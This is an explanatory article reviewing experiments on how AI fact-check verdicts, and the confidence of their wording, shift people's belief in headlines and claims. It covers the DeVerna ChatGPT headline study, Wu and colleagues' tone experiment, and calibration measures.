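# How Confidently Worded AI Fact-Checks Change What People Believe

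## What an AI fact-check verdict is and how its effect is measured

An AI fact-check is an AI system's answer when asked whether a claim is true. The system is usually a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and produces written answers. ChatGPT and Grok both run on LLMs. People ask for these checks in a chat window or, on the social network X, by mentioning the accounts of Grok or Perplexity, chatbots that reply to posts. The main part of the answer is the verdict, which labels the claim true, false or undecided. Undecided verdicts, such as "unverifiable" and "unsure", are called inconclusive.

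LLMs usually sound confident, but their tone is a poor guide to whether they are right. Since 2023, researchers have run experiments to measure how much people's beliefs shift toward an AI fact-check's verdict. It is harder to determine whether the shift comes from the confident wording, the explanation, the evidence, or the fact that an AI wrote the verdict.

### One claim in five forms

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had a mid-sized LLM judge, against two documents, the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as went into building it. Its verdict was "False". The simplest fact-check would be that one-word label alone.

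The control group saw the label "False" with 31% certainty. A second group also saw an explanation of the verdict, which traced the claim to a misquoted text. According to the original text, a badly placed windmill may never generate as much energy as it took to build, while one on a good site could do so in three years or less. A third group instead read an explanation of the uncertainty, which listed the passages that agreed or conflicted with the claim and how each one raised or lowered the 31%.

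A hedge is a phrase that signals uncertainty, as in "I'm not sure, but I think this is false." Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, 2025) wrote answers with hedges such as "It is not clear", answers with emphatic phrases such as "Undoubtedly", and neutral answers with neither. They noticed that the LLM left out hedges by default, so they used its ordinary output as the neutral version.

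The fifth form is a conversation. He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built a chatbot for their experiments in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*. It searched the web and had to open with "True", "False" or "Unverifiable", cite at least three sources, stay under 300 words and close with a follow-up question. People could keep asking questions for as long as they liked.

A conversation like this contains a label, an explanation and evidence. If it changes more minds than a label alone, we can't tell from that comparison which part made the difference. To isolate tone, Wu and colleagues had the LLM rewrite each answer in three tones while keeping the content the same.

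### The verdict, its accuracy and two kinds of confidence

In the windmill case, the verdict is "False", which is correct because a well-placed windmill does repay the energy used to build it. The verdict, its accuracy, the model's internal confidence in it, and the confidence its wording conveys to a reader are four separate things.

Internal confidence comes from how an LLM writes. It produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer *y* to a question *x* is the product of these:

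p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 therefore has a probability of about 0.68. Warren and colleagues used a related measure. Their 31% is derived from entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over "True" and "False". An even split means high entropy and low certainty. The 31% is not the chance that "False" is correct, because the more likely of two options always has a probability of at least 50%. Readers can't be expected to know this, and could easily take "False, 31% certainty" to mean "probably true".

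Confidence wording is the words or numbers that express how sure the system is. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that users see only the text, and that a model's token probabilities can track its accuracy well while its stated confidence tracks it badly. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) traces part of the problem to the model's internals, where one direction tracked accuracy and another tracked stated confidence. The two were weakly aligned (a cosine similarity of +0.26, where +1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite), and the figure dropped to −0.63 when the model solved a problem and rated its confidence in the same response. Using the accuracy signal to adjust the stated confidence improved the match between confidence and accuracy four- to sevenfold, so the model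 had usable information that its stated confidence did not reflect.

Readers add further imprecision when they interpret phrases that express confidence. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) pools older studies in which people assigned percentages to these phrases. In one study, people took "likely" to mean 72% on average. In another, the middle half of the answers for the same word ranged from 55% to 85%. Even "I know for a fact that it's" is only 91% in the pooled table.

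### Calibration

Calibration is how closely a checker's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If a well-calibrated checker judges 100 claims with 80% confidence, it should get about 80 right.

| Checker | Stated confidence | Verdicts that were right | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% on 60 claims, 65% on 40 | 54 of 60, 26 of 40 | 0.145 |
| B | 80% on all 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.160 |
| C | 99% on all 100 | 80 of 100 | 0.196 |

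A and B are both perfectly calibrated, and C is overconfident by 19 points. But B states 80% for every claim, which doesn't help a reader find the 20 errors, while A gives 65% to the claims that need a second look. The Brier score penalizes both overconfidence and this failure to distinguish between claims. It is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better.

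In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 LLMs 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state a probability with each answer. They report that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but the evidence for this is thin because the two models concerned have the same Brier score to three decimals (0.103). A more informative result is that five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among the four options and stating 25% each time. Some of the questions were deliberately unanswerable, such as one about the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day, so the scores do not carry over directly to news claims.

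Developers rarely publish calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public reports on nine recent models and found that none included them. They also say that most benchmarks give models an incentive to sound sure. "I don't know" gets the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model that always guesses scores better than one that abstains.

### What the experiments ask people

Belief is the most direct outcome. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, asked participants a yes/no question about whether a headline was accurate. Wu and colleagues used a slider from 0 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true) that could not rest at 50. This lets them measure both belief shift, which is how far the rating moves toward the AI's position, and belief switch, which is whether the rating crosses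 50. Someone who goes from 30 to 60 after reading that a claim is true has shifted by 30 points and switched. Someone who goes from 70 to 95 has shifted by 25 points without switching, and a yes/no question would miss that change.

He and colleagues asked instead how much people trusted the information in a headline, on a five-point scale from "completely distrust" to "completely trust". This is close to belief, though a person may distrust a headline without thinking it false. Trust in the system is a separate measure of how willing people are to depend on the checker in general. Warren and colleagues measured it with a questionnaire at the end.

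Reliance is what people do with the advice. In the Warren experiment, participants chose for each claim whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research. Using a wrong prediction is overreliance. Trust and reliance tend to go together, but a person in a hurry can follow a system they distrust.

Sharing intention is a person's stated willingness to pass a post on. It must be measured separately from belief because people do not share only what they believe. Pennycook, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, found that whether a headline was true had a large effect on how accurate people judged it to be but little effect on whether they intended to share it. According to the review *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, a headline's fit with the reader's party predicts sharing much better than its truth does. Asking people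 whether a headline is true also makes them think about truth, which changes what they then say they would share, so DeVerna and colleagues asked separate groups about belief and sharing.

Some of the gap between believing and sharing comes from how the questions are phrased. Bell and Buchner (2024), in *Question framing affects accurate-inaccurate discrimination in responses to sharing questions*, noticed that accuracy questions usually begin "To the best of your knowledge" and sharing questions "Would you consider". When they began the sharing question with "To the best of your knowledge", people separated accurate from inaccurate claims better. Stated willingness to share is also only a proxy for behaviour, since most social media users seldom post news, though DeVerna and colleagues cite earlier work in which stated willingness correlates with actual sharing.

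### Discernment

Discernment is the percentage of true headlines a person believes (or would share) minus the percentage of false ones. It includes true headlines because a fact-checker that made people doubt everything would look effective in a study of false headlines alone.

Suppose people believe 60% of true headlines and 40% of false ones. Their discernment is the difference, 20 points. If a checker lowers both figures by 10 points, discernment stays at 20. People have become more suspicious but no better at telling true from false. If the checker lowers only belief in the false headlines, to 30%, discernment rises to 30 points. Because discernment is an average, it can also stay the same when a checker improves people's judgment of some headlines and worsens it for others, so the better studies break the result down by verdict.

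### How the experiments are set up

In a preregistered study, researchers publish their hypotheses and analysis plan before they collect the data, which makes it harder to pick whichever analysis gives the result they want. With random assignment, chance decides who sees which version, so the groups differ systematically only in what they saw. In a between-subjects design, each person sees one version and the researchers compare groups. In a within-subjects design, each person sees several versions and the researchers compare that person's answers across them.

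Wu and colleagues chose a within-subjects design because people differ so much in their prior beliefs and trust in AI. Warren and colleagues combined within- and between-subjects designs: each person saw one type of explanation, but saw right and wrong verdicts at both high and low certainty. In the study by He and colleagues, people rated headlines, checked them with a chatbot and rated them again. No group rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the change could come from being asked twice. Comparing the change after "True" verdicts with the change after "False" verdicts removes much of this effect.

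### What human corrections achieve

The effect of corrections by people is the obvious baseline for judging the effect of an AI verdict. Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, pooled 21 experiments with 14,133 participants. Warning labels from professional fact-checkers reduced belief in false headlines by 27.6% and willingness to share them by 24.7%. These are probably relative reductions, as such figures usually are, so if 40% of people believed a false headline without a label, about 29% would believe it with one. Among participants who most distrusted fact-checkers, the labels reduced belief by 12.9% and willingness to share by 16.7%.

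Corrections from ordinary users have much smaller effects. Altay, Andı and colleagues (2025), in *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation*, showed 3,000 people in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom real Facebook posts about COVID-19, some with a short comment debunking them. Belief and willingness to share fell by 0.01 to 0.17 on a four-point scale, and only two of the twelve comparisons were statistically significant. A link to a news organisation's fact-check made no clear difference. The effects were small partly because few of the British participants believed the false posts in the first place.

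DeVerna and colleagues tested human fact-checks on the same 40 headlines that they used for ChatGPT. Belief discernment rose by 18 points and sharing discernment by 9, mostly because people believed and shared more of the true headlines; belief in the false ones barely changed. The human checks were correct, and each opened by stating flatly that the claim was true or false, then commented on the publisher's reputation. The researchers collected these data a year or more after the control group's, so the 18-point estimate is less reliable than one from random assignment at a single time.

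Researchers disagree about how well corrections work against science misinformation. A meta-analysis by Chan and Albarracín put their average benefit at 0.11 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) contest that null result in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, and Chan and Albarracín (2025) restate it in their reply.

The effects of corrections also fade, often within days or weeks, according to earlier research cited in *Assessing How Fact-Checks Influence Accuracy and Consensus Judgments*. The DeVerna, Wu and He teams all collected ratings in the same session in which people read the verdict, so their results should be compared with the immediate effects of human corrections.

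## ChatGPT's verdicts on 40 political headlines

Later work on AI verdicts takes up the question that DeVerna and colleagues tested in an experiment published in *PNAS* in December 2024. ChatGPT correctly judged 90% of the false headlines to be false, yet people who read its answers became no better at telling true headlines from false ones. The answers date from 25 January 2023 and came from a version of GPT-3.5 that had no web search and is no longer available. Dolan (2025), in *ChatGPT fact-checks can reduce trust in accurate headlines, study finds*, quotes DeVerna as calling it "now outdated". Its accuracy tells us little about today's chatbots, but people may still respond in the same way to right, wrong and undecided answers.

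### The experiment

The survey company Qualtrics recruited a sample that matched the US population on gender, age, race, education and party. Every participant saw the same 40 headlines about US politics in random order, laid out like Facebook posts. Twenty were true and came from outlets such as the *New York Times* and Fox News. The other 20 were false and came from the fact-checking site Snopes, and most of them were originally written as satire. Half of each kind favoured Democrats and half favoured Republicans.

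Participants answered "Yes" or "No" about each headline. Some said whether they believed it, and the rest said whether they would consider sharing it. Both sets had four groups of 241 to 311 people each. A control group saw the headlines alone. A "forced" group saw ChatGPT's answer under every headline, and an "optional" group could click to see it. The last group saw fact-checks written by people. The ChatGPT groups knew their fact-checks came from ChatGPT and had been warned in the survey that it could be inaccurate.

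The researchers opened a new chat for each headline, told ChatGPT that they had seen the claim that day, and asked whether it was likely to be true. They left out the publisher's name and recorded the first answer. Three of the researchers then labeled each answer "true", "false" or "unsure", and the label chosen by the majority was used.

To check attention, the researchers instructed participants to answer "Yes" to a headline about the sky being yellow. They excluded everyone who failed, between 50% and 67% of people depending on the group, which left 2,159 participants. But anyone who clicked "Yes" on every headline also passed, and no fact-check could have changed that person's answers.

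### What ChatGPT answered

ChatGPT called 18 of the 20 false headlines false and left the other two undecided. It did much worse on the 20 true headlines, calling three true (15%) and four false (20%) and leaving 13 undecided (65%).

The dates probably explain most of this. All the true headlines appeared between 16 August and 3 September 2022, and the model's knowledge stopped in 2021. It could reject many of the false ones simply because they were implausible. For example, it answered "Trump Threatens To Sue Founding Fathers" by saying that the founding fathers are dead. DeVerna and colleagues call the difficulty with recent events the "breaking news problem" and suggest live web search as a remedy, and He and colleagues later built search into their chatbot. Search may not be enough, though. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence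 Can Help* describes a later study by DeVerna in which the most promising approach was to give the model a curated database of evidence.

ChatGPT almost never gave a flat "true" or "false". Thirteen of the 18 correct answers on false headlines opened with "It is highly unlikely that this claim is true", and most also recommended checking credible sources. Ten of the 13 undecided answers on true headlines opened with "It is possible that". The tone changed along with the verdict, so this experiment can't separate their effects.

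Restricting the answers to "True" or "False" did not fix the problem. When the researchers repeated the test with this restriction in 2024, GPT-3.5 called 13 of the 20 true headlines false, up from four, and two of the false headlines true. Also asking for a rationale reduced the number of true headlines it called false by only one.

Even so, the original answers contained useful information. Someone who believed every headline except the ones ChatGPT called false would have been right about 34 of the 40, or 85%, compared with roughly 70% for the control group. But participants could not have known that an undecided answer usually meant a true headline, and the rule might fail badly on a different set of headlines.

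### Belief and sharing

In the control group, people believed true headlines about 39 percentage points more often than false ones. This gap, called discernment, was 4.5 points smaller in the forced group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, ran from a loss of 10.0 points to a gain of 0.9, so the result is compatible with considerable harm but very little benefit. In the optional group, discernment was only 0.3 points lower than in the control group.

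Sharing discernment was about 8.5 points in the control group and less than a point lower in both ChatGPT groups. The human fact-checks brought gains of 18 and 9 points, and the 9-point gain roughly doubled sharing discernment.

DeVerna and colleagues then split the headlines by truth and by verdict, an analysis they had not committed to in advance. Belief in true headlines fell by 12.75 points when ChatGPT labeled them false, an example of the tainted truth effect, in which a wrong label reduces belief in accurate content. Belief in false headlines rose by 9.12 points when ChatGPT's verdict was unsure.

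The sharing results only partly match the belief results. Willingness to share rose by 9.77 points for false headlines with an unsure verdict, a borderline result (p = 0.05), and by 11.09 points for true headlines that ChatGPT called true. Wrong "false" verdicts on true headlines made people believe those headlines less but did not make them less willing to share them.

The table below gives the differences in percentage points between the forced and control groups for every combination. DeVerna and colleagues adjusted these figures for age and education, so they differ slightly from the ones above.

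| Headline and verdict | Number of headlines | Change in belief | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, called true | 3 | +4.8 | +9.1 |
| True, unsure | 13 | +1.2 | +4.5 |
| True, called false | 4 | −12.0 | +1.5 |
| False, unsure | 2 | +9.8 | +7.8 |
| False, called false | 18 | +2.9 | +4.7 |

Weighting each row by its number of headlines, belief in true headlines fell by 0.9 points on average and belief in false ones rose by 3.6, which together make up the 4.5-point loss of discernment. The four mislabelled true headlines account for 2.4 points of the loss. The largest contribution, 2.6 points, comes from the 18 false headlines that ChatGPT got right, but it may well be noise. Belief in those headlines rose by 2.9 points, with a standard error of 3.0 points once the analysis allows for each person judging many headlines. The paper's title says that AI fact-checks "can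 decrease" discernment, which is true of particular verdicts, but the experiment does not establish an overall decrease.

For sharing, the same calculation gives a rise of 4.6 points for true headlines and 5.0 for false ones. If these rises are real, ChatGPT's answers made people slightly more willing to share both kinds of headline, which would leave discernment roughly unchanged. In a study of only true headlines, this would have looked like a success.

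Surprisingly, ChatGPT's 18 correct verdicts did not reduce belief in false headlines. Distrust of AI can't be the whole explanation, because the human fact-checks barely reduced belief either, even though many of them identified the story's source as a satire site. Participants who clicked "Yes" on everything would produce this pattern, but the published figures don't show how many did this.

### How much six headlines can show

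The two harmful effects were measured on very few headlines, four that ChatGPT wrongly judged false and two false ones it was unsure about. Hundreds of people judged each headline, so the estimates are fairly precise for these particular headlines. The interval is 6.9 to 18.7 points for the 12.75-point drop and 1.7 to 16.4 for the 9.12-point rise. But the intervals only account for variation among people reading these same headlines. The effects could differ for other headlines, and recruiting more participants would not show by how much. In the sharing analysis, the software could not compute some of the standard errors for the false headlines ChatGPT was unsure about. The researchers write that this was probably because there were only two.

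The four wrong "false" verdicts also differ a good deal. One true headline reported that Digital World Acquisition Corp was urging shareholders to delay a merger with Donald Trump's media firm. ChatGPT made a confident error, replying that it knew of no such company and that Trump was not involved in any media business. Two other headlines reported that Trump had promised to pardon some of the January 6 rioters and had revived claims that Joe Biden has dementia. ChatGPT replied that, as of its 2021 cutoff, Trump had made no such recent statements, which a careful reader could take to mean that the model had no information about 2022. The researchers coded both answers as "false", but they coded as "unsure" a similar answer about Senator Lindsey Graham, in which ChatGPT was "not aware of" a recent court ruling. The 12.75 points therefore average over both flat errors and answers close to "I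 don't know".

The unsure verdicts on false headlines have a similar problem. There were two such headlines, both satire aimed at Trump supporters. One claimed that a Trump voter wanted Taco Bell shut down for being "too Mexican". ChatGPT replied that someone with racist views might want this, but that it was hard to tell without more context. The other claimed that a pro-Trump group used blackface to pretend it had Black members. ChatGPT said that it could not verify the claim, and that the group would probably face strong condemnation if it were true. Both answers treat the story as something that could have happened, so the extra belief could have come from that or from the uncertainty they express.

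Another possible explanation is that participants in the forced group, who read "highly unlikely" under one absurd headline after another, may have taken an answer without those words as mild approval. That inference would have been reasonable for this set, since 13 of the 15 headlines with an unsure verdict were true.

DeVerna and colleagues note that their result conflicts with earlier research in which people took uncertain fact-checks to mean "false". Their own data are also mixed: the 13 unsure verdicts on true headlines barely changed belief, and this is the best-supported estimate of an unsure verdict's effect because it rests on the most headlines. The evidence that wrong "false" verdicts lower belief is stronger than the evidence that unsure verdicts raise it, but both effects need testing on more headlines.

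### People who chose to see the answer

People in the optional group opened a little over half of the fact-checks on average, but few individuals opened close to that number. About half of them opened nearly all (36.7 of 40 on average), and the others opened only a handful (7.5 on average).

When ChatGPT correctly called a headline false, people were 29 points more likely to believe the headline if they had opened the fact-check. The difference was 28 points for false headlines on which its verdict was unsure. People were also 29 to 39 points more willing to share headlines they had checked, whatever the verdict.

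These differences do not show that reading the answers caused belief. Participants chose which fact-checks to open, so the checked and unchecked headlines differ in who judged them and what those people already thought. Comparing the whole optional group with the control group avoids this problem, because participants were randomly assigned to the two groups. If opening a fact-check had raised belief in false headlines by nearly 30 points, and people opened about half of the fact-checks, that belief should have been about 15 points higher in the optional group than in the control group, but it was only 0.5 points higher.

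DeVerna and colleagues suspect that many people had made up their minds before they opened a fact-check, and wanted to confirm their beliefs or see whether the AI was wrong. People who click "Yes" out of habit would also open more fact-checks, and would then say that they believe more headlines and are willing to share more of them.

ChatGPT's answers may still have influenced what people believed. Among unchecked headlines, people believed the true ones that ChatGPT had mislabelled about 49 points more often than the false ones it had labelled correctly. Among checked headlines, the gap was only 5 points. The gap would shrink if people followed the labels, but it might also shrink if people who are bad at judging headlines ask for help more often.

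### Why the human fact-checks did better

The experiment does not show that people trust human fact-checkers more than ChatGPT, because the two kinds of fact-check differed in several ways at once, and the fourth group was never told that people had written the fact-checks it saw.

The most obvious difference is accuracy. The human fact-checks labeled all 20 true headlines true, while ChatGPT labeled only three of them true. Nearly all of the human advantage came from true headlines, so accuracy alone might explain much of it. It may not explain all of it, because ChatGPT's three correct "true" verdicts raised belief by about 5 points, while the human fact-checks raised belief in true headlines by nearly 16, though three headlines are too few to be sure.

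ChatGPT's answers, even when right, were also mostly longer and vaguer than the human fact-checks, which were short and direct. For example, its answer on whether Biden has "superfans", which the researchers coded as "true", digressed into what the word might mean to different people.

The human fact-checks also drew on the publisher's reputation, which ChatGPT couldn't do without the publisher's name.

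Collection of the human data did not begin until March 2024, when the true headlines were about a year and a half old, so some participants may have known how the stories turned out. In the sharing part, 60% of the human group failed the attention check, compared with 50% of the control group. The researchers think this difference may reflect changes in how Qualtrics recruited participants.

The 18-point gain shows that accurate, direct fact-checks that vouch for the source can work well, but not which of those qualities caused the gain or whether the same text would have been less effective under ChatGPT's name.

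### Combining judgments instead of giving advice

In all of these conditions, people read the fact-check before they answered. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used the same data to test an alternative in which nobody sees the AI's answer. A person and the AI judge the headline independently. If they agree, their verdict stands; otherwise, a second person who has seen neither judgment breaks the tie. An earlier paper, *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), found this procedure up to 10 points more accurate than a majority vote among people alone.

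If everyone's errors are independent, the accuracy of the procedure depends only on the accuracy of the people (*h*) and of the AI (*a*):

accuracy = *h* × *a* + *h* × (1 − *a*) × *h* + (1 − *h*) × *a* × *h*

The terms cover the three ways of reaching the right answer: the person and the AI are both right, only the person is right and the tie-breaker agrees, or only the AI is right and the tie-breaker agrees. If people are right 70% of the time and ChatGPT is right 52% of the time, the figure Berger and colleagues use, the terms are 0.36, 0.24 and 0.11, which add up to 71%. People who read ChatGPT's answers were right about 67% of the time.

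Using existing data, Berger and colleagues paired the answers of the 241 people in the control group in every possible way, added ChatGPT's verdicts, and compared the results with the forced group. The procedure came out 3.0 points ahead, but the interval runs from −4.2 to +9.9, so it may have no advantage on headlines. It also needed an average of 1.48 people per headline instead of one.

The evidence is much stronger across all ten datasets analyzed, which include skin cancer diagnosis and deepfake detection. The average advantage was 4.45 points, with an interval of 3.73 to 5.27. It arises because people tend to stick to their own view. When the AI disagreed with them and was right, people who received its answer as advice adopted it only 34% of the time, while tie-breakers sided with it 71% of the time. But tie-breakers rejected wrong AI answers only 47% of the time, against 80% for those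 who received advice. The gains outweigh the losses when the AI is usually right, as it was in 77% of cases across the ten datasets.

ChatGPT's 52% accuracy on the headlines is partly due to how its verdicts were coded. Berger and colleagues counted every "unsure" as wrong, which meant treating it as "false" for a true headline and "true" for a false one. Nobody could apply that rule without already knowing which headlines were true. If every "unsure" had counted as "true", ChatGPT would have scored 85%. A more natural rule would be to ignore the AI when it is unsure and let people decide, but the reanalysis does not test this.

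The procedure could suit a newsroom or a platform that has to label many posts and can call on a second person to break ties. Someone asking a chatbot at home has no such person and sees the AI's answer as advice.

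## The same answer worded with low, medium and high confidence

In the headline experiment, ChatGPT's tone changed along with its verdict, so the results can't show which of the two affected readers. Wu and colleagues separated them by having an LLM write an answer and then reword it to sound less or more sure. Their experiment, released in November 2025, is the most direct test of whether the confidence of the wording affects belief on its own. Hedged answers changed people's beliefs about a third less than plain ones did, while emphatic answers changed them no more than plain ones, and possibly less.

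### One answer in three tones

The answers below are made up, but they follow the researchers' recipe. The claim is that Mount Kilimanjaro is in Kenya.

| Tone | Answer |
|---|---|
| Low confidence (hedged) | I'm not sure, but this might be false. Kilimanjaro is possibly in Tanzania, according to Encyclopaedia Britannica. |
| Medium confidence (neutral) | This is false. Kilimanjaro is in Tanzania, according to Encyclopaedia Britannica. |
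| High confidence (emphatic) | I can confidently say that this is false. Kilimanjaro is undoubtedly in Tanzania, according to Encyclopaedia Britannica. |

The neutral answer, labeled "medium" confidence, states the verdict flatly in the LLM's default style. The label is misleading because most readers probably think this answer sounds quite sure. Wu and colleagues' finding that medium confidence changed beliefs most is therefore a finding about a chatbot's ordinary style. Nobody in the experiment saw an answer that said "probably false" or gave a probability of 70%.

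The hedged tone combined different kinds of hedges. "I'm not sure" expresses doubt about a verdict, while "I cannot provide a definitive answer" comes close to giving no verdict. Some hedges were in the first person and others were impersonal ("It is not clear"), but the experiment did not test the effect of this difference.

The researchers also varied how much information each answer contained. A short answer had one citation, one key fact and at most one statistic, and a detailed answer had at least two of each. Combining the two levels of detail with the three tones gave six versions, a 2 × 3 design.

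The participants were 304 adults in the United States. About 85% had a bachelor's degree or higher, and 94% had at least moderate trust in AI, so they were probably more receptive to it than the general public. Each person completed 24 scored trials, 12 on factual claims and 12 on opinions, and saw each of the six versions twice in each task. The factual claims came from questions people had typed into a search engine, and the opinions came from a Reddit forum. The AI was always right on the factual claims, though participants didn't know this. It agreed with the participant half the time on the opinions.

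In each trial, the participant rated the claim on a slider, read the AI's answer and said which side the AI had taken. They then rated the claim again, with their first rating still marked on the slider. They never found out whether they had been right.

### Calculating the switch and the shift

Wu and colleagues subtracted 50 from every rating on the 0–100 slider, so a negative number means that the person thinks the claim false and a positive number means that they think it true. Call the first rating *x*ᵢ and the second *x*ₚ. The AI's position, *a*, is +1 if it says the claim is true and −1 if it says the claim is false. The two measures are:

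belief switch = 1 if *x*ᵢ × *x*ₚ < 0, and 0 otherwise

belief shift = *a* × (*x*ₚ − *x*ᵢ)

Suppose someone rates the Kilimanjaro claim at 64, reads that it is false and lowers the rating to 41. Then *x*ᵢ is 14, *x*ₚ is −9 and *a* is −1. The product of *x*ᵢ and *x*ₚ is −126, which is negative, so this is a switch. The shift is −1 × (−9 − 14), or 23 points toward the AI. If the person had instead raised the rating to 70, there would be no switch and the shift would be −1 × (20 − 14), or −6. The researchers call a move away from the AI a deviation.

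The switch measure counts changes in either direction. It includes people who agreed with the AI at first and then disagreed, even though the AI failed to persuade them.

### What changed with the tone

Across all three tones, the share of factual claims that people judged correctly rose from 63.3% to 80.0%. On opinions, the share of trials in which people agreed with the AI rose from 50.0% to 65.2%. The average shift was 15.4 points for facts and 10.9 for opinions.

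The next table compares the tones. The percentages in its second and third rows are the paper's counts divided by the 2,432 trials in each tone.

| | Hedged | Neutral | Emphatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift toward the AI, in points | 10.6 | 15.6 | 13.2 |
| Trials in which people moved away from the AI | 22.7% | 17.6% | 17.5% |
| Trials in which people misread the AI's side | 10.1% | 9.0% | 10.2% |
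| How much people felt the AI influenced them (0–100) | 56.7 | 63.1 | 61.9 |

These figures pool facts and opinions, so they are not estimates for fact-checks alone.

Neutral and emphatic answers both changed how sure people were of their view, in either direction, significantly more than hedged answers did. Only neutral answers had a significant effect on whether people switched views, roughly doubling the odds compared with hedged answers.

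We can be fairly confident that an emphatic tone didn't work better than a neutral one, but much less confident that it worked worse. Wu and colleagues compared both tones with the hedged one but report no test of emphatic against neutral. Their regression puts the neutral answers 5.84 points above the hedged ones and the emphatic answers 3.42 points above, each with a standard error of 1.16. If the difference of 2.4 points has a similar standard error, it is only just significant. Because of how the regression is set up, these estimates also apply only to the short answers.

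The hedged answers still shifted people's beliefs by 10.6 points, about two-thirds as much as the neutral ones. What the AI said therefore persuaded people more than how sure it sounded.

Apart from the effect of confidence, detailed answers more than doubled the odds of a switch and produced larger shifts than short ones. How much larger is unclear because the paper gives the same average, 11.6 points, for both. If 11.6 is right for the short answers, the other averages imply about 14.7 for the detailed ones. Detail would then have added about 3 points, compared with 5 for leaving out the hedges. The detailed answers had more citations, facts and statistics all at once, so we don't know which of these mattered.

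The average shift was 10 to 16 points, but individual reactions varied widely. Most shifts were between 0 and 25 points, with a second, smaller cluster around 50 where people had changed sides. In 21% of trials, people switched to the AI's side, and in 22% they didn't move at all. In 19% they moved away from the AI's side, often because they had misunderstood the answer. People who misread which side the AI took moved away from its actual position 75% of the time, compared with 13% for everyone else.

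People with weak initial beliefs, whose first rating was within 25 points of the middle, moved the most, and tone made the most difference to them. This is partly due to the scale, since a person who starts at 95 and reads that the claim is true can move up only five points. But the pattern still matters for fact-checking because people are likely to ask about claims they are unsure of.

### Limits and misprints

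The AI was always right about the facts, so every shift toward it made people's beliefs more accurate, and the experiment can't show whether an emphatic wrong answer is more persuasive than a neutral wrong answer. In the opinion trials, the AI argued for and against people's views equally often and still moved them by 10.9 points, which hints that people will follow it in either direction. But an opinion has no correct answer that a well-informed reader could use to reject what the AI says.

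Wu and colleagues also excluded ten people who got fewer than half of the factual claims right. Because the AI was always right, people who didn't follow it were more likely to score below half, so the rule may have removed some of the people the AI persuaded least. This can't have mattered much, because even if none of the ten had shifted at all, including them would have lowered the average shift by only about 0.4 points.

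A more serious misprint in the text gives the deviation rate for emphatic answers as 45.1%, which would mean that emphasis backfired nearly half the time. The paper's table lists 425 deviations after emphatic answers, or 17.5%. In the sentence before the misprint, the researchers write that neutral answers led to more deviation than hedged ones, but the table shows the opposite. That sentence also repeats the coefficient and standard error from the analysis of switches, so the researchers probably copied the passage and did not finish editing it.

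Wu and colleagues were due to present the paper at a conference in Valencia in June 2026. Their lab's announcement links to the November 2025 text, so they may never have corrected these errors.

### Why emphasis might not help

The simplest explanation for why emphatic answers did no better than neutral ones is that a plain "This is false" already sounds certain, so "undoubtedly" adds little. That would not explain why emphatic answers might do worse.

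Wu and colleagues suggest that very confident wording triggers resistance. We might then expect people to move away from the AI more often after emphatic answers, but the rates were nearly identical (17.5% and 17.6%). Resistance could be milder, with people softening their view but refusing to change sides. That would fit the results for switches, but so would several other explanations.

Some readers may also suspect that a very confident source is claiming more than it knows. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, measured how reflective people are with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of problems with tempting wrong answers. Less reflective people took high confidence as a sign of expertise, but more reflective people tended to take it as a sign of incompetence and thought moderately confident forecasters were more expert. If both kinds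 of people took part in the tone experiment, their reactions would partly cancel out, and emphasis would have little effect on average.

This suspicion went away when the situation made high certainty reasonable. "Undoubtedly" is more reasonable in a statement about where a mountain is than in one about whether schools should require uniforms. If suspicion explains the harm from emphatic wording, that harm should be greater in the opinion task than in the fact-checking task. The published comparison of tones pools the two tasks, but analyzing their data separately could test this.

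Awkward phrasing could explain the result. The LLM produced the hedged and emphatic answers by rewriting the neutral ones, and a sentence with "I can confidently say" added to it may read awkwardly, however confident it sounds. People misread both rewritten versions slightly more often than the neutral one, which fits this explanation, but the difference is too small to be good evidence. A fairer comparison would include neutral answers that the LLM had also rewritten. The researchers also asked readers only which side the AI had taken, not how sure it sounded, so we don't know whether readers noticed the difference between neutral and emphatic answers.

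Finally, each participant saw all three tones from what appeared to be the same AI. Someone who has just read "I'm not sure" may infer from the next plain answer that the AI is sure this time. Palmeira and Heath similarly found that forecasters seemed more expert when their confidence varied from one prediction to the next. A chatbot that never hedges provides no such contrast, so its plain answers might be less persuasive than the ones in this experiment.

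### Confident advisers

Psychologists studied the effects of confidence in human advisers long before chatbots existed. In *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, Price and Stone (2004) asked college students to evaluate two fictional financial advisers who estimated how likely stocks were to go up. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident one. Price and Stone attribute this to a confidence heuristic, in which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often.

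The heuristic predicts that neutral answers will be more persuasive than hedged ones, and emphatic answers more persuasive than neutral ones. Only the first prediction held in the tone experiment.

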